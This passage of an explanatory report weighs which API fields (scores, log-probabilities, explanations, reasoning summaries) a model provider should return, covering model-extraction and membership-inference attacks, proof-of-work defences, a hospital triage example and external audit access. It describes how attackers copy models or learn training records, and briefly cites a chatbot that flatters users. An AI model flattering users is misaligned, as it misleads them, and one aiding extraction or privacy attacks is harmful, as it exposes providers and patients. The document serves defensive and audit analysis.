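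| Explanations | People affected by automated decisions | The model's rule, and clues about training records | One example with a safety margin, only for the person concerned | Fewer options for that person | Roughly where the boundary lies |
| Reasoning summaries | Developers looking for mistakes | Enough to rebuild useful mathematical reasoning | Hide the full trace, or the summary too | Mistakes are harder to trace | The answer, from which others can still invent reasoning |
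| Encrypted reasoning | Agents that continue a task | Full traces, and passwords in published logs | Tie each block to its conversation and account | Errors in programs that edit conversations | Some traces, after many more attempts |

### Products, conveniences, accidents and duties

Customers pay for answer text and embeddings, so a provider can't withhold them. It has to reduce the risk by changing how it trains the model or being more careful about who gets access. Most customers could manage without confidence scores, log-probabilities or reasoning summaries, so these are easier to restrict. But this depends on the customer, since a fraud team that has to rank payments is mainly paying for the confidence score.

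Packet sizes leaked information by accident. No customer wanted them to vary with the length of each word, so the only drawback of padding them was a little extra data. Providers should look for such accidents early, before customers depend on them. For example, when Anthropic tied encrypted reasoning blocks to their conversations, programs that edited earlier messages started getting errors.

The law requires explanations of some automated decisions, so a lender can't withhold them, however much they reveal. It can still choose a form of explanation that helps the applicant more than it helps someone trying to copy the model.

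### Five questions about each field

A field can be essential to one product and unnecessary in another, so a provider should ask these questions separately for each product:

1. Does the product fail without the field? The provider can switch it off for a few willing customers and see what breaks.
2. Who uses it, and for what? If only 3 per cent of customers use log-probabilities, the other 97 per cent don't need access to them.
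3. What can an attacker learn from it that the other fields don't already reveal?
4. Would a less precise version do, such as a rounded score?
5. Can anyone undo the harm? A developer can replace a leaked password in minutes, but nobody can make an insurer forget a diagnosis.

The third question is the hardest. Let *L*(*S*) be the success rate of the best known attack that uses a set of fields *S*. The added leakage of another field *f* is then

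*L*(*S* with *f*) − *L*(*S*)

Suppose an attacker who sees only labels can correctly tell whether someone was in the training data 55 per cent of the time, and that seeing the confidence score, the explanation or both raises this to 80 per cent. A provider that tests removing one field at a time would find no benefit and keep both, although removing both would lower the rate to 55 per cent. One defence had a similar flaw because it distorted confidence scores but left the explanations unchanged.

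Two fields can also be more dangerous together than separately. In 2024, extracting a model's final layer with logit bias cost a tenth as much when the API also returned log-probabilities. Any measurement of added leakage is provisional because someone may find a better attack.

A provider should act on weaker evidence when the harm can't be undone. NIST describes machine unlearning, which removes a person's record from a trained model, sometimes by retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning does not retrieve information that an attacker has already taken.

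The provider can then choose one of five options:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Return the field | The product fails without it, or it adds almost no leakage | The answer text, or the token count on a bill |
| Make it coarser | Customers need only an approximate value | A score rounded to two decimal places |
| Restrict it to known users | A few customers need the exact value and will sign a contract | Log-probabilities for a university laboratory |
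| Keep it on the server | A program needs it later, but no person has to read it | Reasoning stored between two steps of a task |
| Withhold it | Few people need it, or the harm would be severe and permanent | A real patient's record used as an explanation |

### Limits, prices and identity checks

A provider can also make copying slower or more expensive without changing the response, by limiting queries or using tools that detect suspicious ones. NIST warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get round both. Limits work best when honest customers' needs are predictable. A clinic that sees 50 patients a day has no reason to send 10,000 queries, but a software company might.

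Raising the price for everyone is a poor defence because a copier pays once and customers keep paying. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini cost researchers $173.28. If OpenAI raised its prices tenfold, a copier would pay $1,733 for the same data, while the annual bill for a customer who sent 10,000 similar requests every day would rise from about $63,000 to $632,000. A surcharge works better when it applies to requests that copiers need and customers rarely send.

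Identity checks make query limits more effective, because the provider can set a limit for a whole organisation instead of one account. But they shut out some honest users and leave the provider with identity documents to protect, so it makes sense to reserve them for the riskier fields. For example, a provider might return labels to anyone but scores only to verified organisations.

### Making users solve puzzles

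Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed making a user's computer spend time solving a puzzle before the user can read a prediction. The server sends a string of characters, and the computer tries different endings until a standard function turns the whole string into a binary number starting with *k* zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a thousand for ten zeros and a million for 20. The server can check the solution in one step.

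The server makes the puzzles harder as the total information a customer's queries reveal rises above what an honest customer would get from the same number of queries. It estimates how much each query reveals by having up to 250 models, trained on different parts of the data, vote on the answer. A query counts as more revealing when the models disagree.

The table shows the results for a model that recognises handwritten digits.

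| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with pictures of digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4 per cent |
| Skilled copier with pictures of digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5 per cent |
| Copier with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7 per cent |
| Copier with artificial images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2 per cent |

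The copier who sent unrelated photographs had to wait almost 300 times as long. But making the most accurate copy took only eight extra seconds, because the skilled copier sent the same kind of pictures as an ordinary user. The scheme slows down people who lack suitable data, but a commercial rival often has plenty of it.

Dziedzic and colleagues designed the scheme to at most double honest users' waiting time, and the actual increase was 14 per cent for digits and 23 per cent for a set of small photographs. They acknowledge that the puzzles use energy and that people with faster computers solve them sooner. Replacing the puzzles with chips that can prove they have waited for a set time would save energy, but not every user has such a chip.

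Someone copying the model could also spread the queries across many accounts so that no account's total gets high. The researchers suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query, but left this for future work.

The puzzles also cost copiers less than the waiting times suggest. If a rented processor costs five cents an hour, the 5.9 hours cost about 30 cents. A surcharge of a few dollars would deter copiers more, and the provider would keep the money. Puzzles make more sense for a free, anonymous service that can't charge its users.

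### A hospital's triage model

Suppose a hospital trains a small neural network on the records of 8,000 patients with heart failure. Forty clinics use the model to decide which patients with breathing trouble need a hospital bed that day. Each clinic enters 20 details, such as age and pulse, for each of about 50 patients a day. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The model could return a label ("today" or "can wait"), an exact score, and an explanation showing how much each detail affected the score. The hospital doesn't sell the model, so a copy would do the hospital little harm. Its main concern is that an insurer might discover that someone's record was among the 8,000 and so learn that the person has heart failure, a disclosure the hospital could never undo.

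The product fails without the label. The score matters too, because on a busy day a clinic might have 12 patients labelled "today" and only eight beds. If three of the 12 are in serious danger and staff have only the labels, on average one of the three will not get a bed. But staff don't need the exact score. Five risk bands would be enough if, for example, the highest band held five patients, including the three in danger.

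The explanation helps a nurse notice mistakes, such as a pulse entered as 180 instead of 80. Naming the two most important details is enough for this. The nurse would learn little more from seeing the exact effect of all 20 details, but seeing them would help someone copy the model or test whether a person was in the training data.

We can estimate how much these changes protect the model. An exact score and 20 exact effects, each stored as a 32-bit number, carry up to 672 bits. Five bands carry at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and there are 190 possible pairs of details, which carry at most 7.6. The label adds nothing if it follows from the band. If the network has 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each, or 320,000 bits in all, then recovering them exactly would take at least:

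- 477 full responses, which one clinic would receive in ten days
- about 32,000 coarse responses, which it would receive in about 21 months

A copy that was only about as accurate would take far fewer queries. The coarser response protects the patients more, because anyone testing whether a record was in the training data would need a slower attack, such as one that uses only labels. If that attack took 300 queries per person, a limit of 150 queries a day for each clinic would make it take two days, and 300 nearly identical patients would stand out in the hospital's logs.

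Response times can also reveal private information. Suppose the model checks urgent cases twice, so their answers take 0.6 seconds while others take 0.2. Someone watching the clinic's network could tell which patients were urgent. The hospital can hold every answer until 0.6 seconds after the request and pad it to one kilobyte. Patients would wait at most 0.4 seconds longer, and 2,000 answers a day would use only two megabytes.

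Training with differential privacy would protect the 8,000 patients better. But if it lowered the model's accuracy from 91 to 89 per cent, 40 more patients a day would get the wrong label. Since only 40 clinics use the model, all under contract, the hospital might reasonably decide against it.

Before deciding, the hospital should test the risk. One method NIST describes is to plant invented records in the training data and see whether an attacker can detect them. The hospital could train a test copy with 100 invented patients and ask its security staff to tell them from 100 other invented patients left out of the training data. If the staff were right well over half the time, coarser responses and contracts would not be enough.

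### The same model open to the public

If the hospital puts the model on a public website, it no longer knows who is querying the model. An insurer could open hundreds of accounts, and no contract would stop it. Differential privacy then becomes worth the loss in accuracy.

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that an applicant's record is in the data. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, no number of queries can justify raising that estimate above 5.3 per cent. A larger ε weakens the guarantee. According to NIST, the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, which would not prevent the insurer from becoming almost certain that the record is in the data.

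Once the hospital has trained a model this way, the guarantee holds whichever fields it returns:

| Field | For clinics | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Return it | Return it, with advice on what to do next |
| Score | Five bands | Leave it out, because people may misread it |
| Explanation | The two main details | The main reasons in plain words |
| Timing and size | The same for every answer | The same for every answer |
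| Training | Ordinary, if the privacy test goes well | Differentially private |
| Access | Contracts and 150 queries a day | Open, with limits to keep the site running |

The hospital now omits the score because someone told they have an 8 per cent risk might stay at home when they should see a doctor. The hospital still has to even out timing and packet sizes, because differential privacy in training doesn't protect the people who use the website.

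The hospital could even publish the model. This would let doctors elsewhere use it and researchers check it, without weakening the guarantee for any patient. But the model could reveal facts about the patients as a group, such as how many also have a drinking problem. If the hospital sold the model, it would also have a commercial reason to keep it private.

### What auditors need

Suppose a patients' group suspects that the triage model underestimates how much danger women are in. The group could submit pairs of invented patients who differ only in sex and compare the results. But the model might treat women worse because of another detail, such as a symptom that men report more often. The group might need a huge number of queries, or access to the model's internals, to find that detail.

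*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries and read answers will miss important problems. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

One of their examples is a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only the answers can try many conversations with liberal and conservative users, but failing to find flattery proves little. An auditor who can see the model's internal activity can test whether it contains any trace of the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model can't tailor its answers to those politics. Methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect, so finding no trace would be stronger evidence,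 but not proof.

Even log-probabilities can save an auditor a lot of work. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who sees only text needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the word is a single token, an auditor with access to its log-probability can get the probability of that answer from one response.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit. Query access provides direct evidence about the real system and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's argument, because a minimum for every audit still allows deeper access for the important ones.

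Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access to the model:

| Level | What evaluators can use | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers, and in some cases full reasoning and versions without safety training or filters | A small update, or a model that poses little risk |
| 2 | Also log-probabilities, some internal activity, and fine-tuning on their own data | A large jump in ability |
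| 3 | Also all internal activity and gradients | A model whose release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators at the second level could work out a model's width from log-probabilities, as researchers did in 2024. They think companies can probably manage such risks with temporary accounts, records of what evaluators do and confidentiality agreements.

Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's own servers, so the parameters stay there. The developer would still have to check what the tests return, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. For the deepest access, auditors could work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. The researchers add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire each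 other's staff.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

In practice, outside evaluators have had much less access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers eight companies. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai gave some evaluators a version without safety training or filters. Google turned off the filters for its evaluators, whom it did not name. The document lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and doesn't mention any company giving evaluators logits, gradients or internal activity.

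Evaluators also had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had one week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. OpenAI's longest testing period for GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, and xAI allowed more than five weeks.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign agree to let independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

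The Future of Life Institute lists logits, gradients, internal activity and full reasoning as examples of the access evaluators should receive. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. But it specifies only "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define this in practical terms.

Under the code, the EU's AI Office can ask companies directly for a detailed description of a model's architecture, and they must provide it. This would presumably include the model's width, which OpenAI asked researchers in 2024 to keep secret. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests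 for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Secrecy that protects the provider

A provider can also cite security to hide its own failings. Zhou and colleagues point out that the API is the customer's only way to see which model it received and what it is paying for. Withholding log-probabilities makes it harder for rivals to study the model, but also for customers to notice that the provider has substituted a cheaper one. They found no cryptographic or hardware protection in their survey that customers could use against a dishonest provider without that provider's help. None of the standards and regulations they reviewed addressed this problem from the customer's side.

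Casper and colleagues say that developers have strong incentives to limit outside access unless the law requires it. They cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the AI Act, when the company told the EU that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call Google's claim unsubstantiated.

A provider can keep information from rivals and still show it to auditors, but this works only if the auditors are free to report what they find. Evaluators who tested GPT-5 before its release needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI had the final say on what appeared in its own report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. The EU code has stricter written rules, requiring evaluators to be financially independent and free from the company's control in reaching their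 conclusions.

Another reply is that regulators can see what the public can't. Customers then have to trust the regulator, because the code lets companies remove commercially sensitive details from the summaries they publish. It is reasonable to withhold a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, but harder to justify withholding a fact that would only embarrass the company.

A provider that withholds a field for security should therefore say which attack the field would help and roughly how much. It should also look for a limited version of the field that still lets customers check its claims. For example, it could let a registered auditor choose 100 prompts a day and see the log-probability of one token for each. The auditor could use these log-probabilities to notice if the model changed. Measuring a width of 4,096 requires more than 16 million of them, which the auditor would need about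 460 years to collect.
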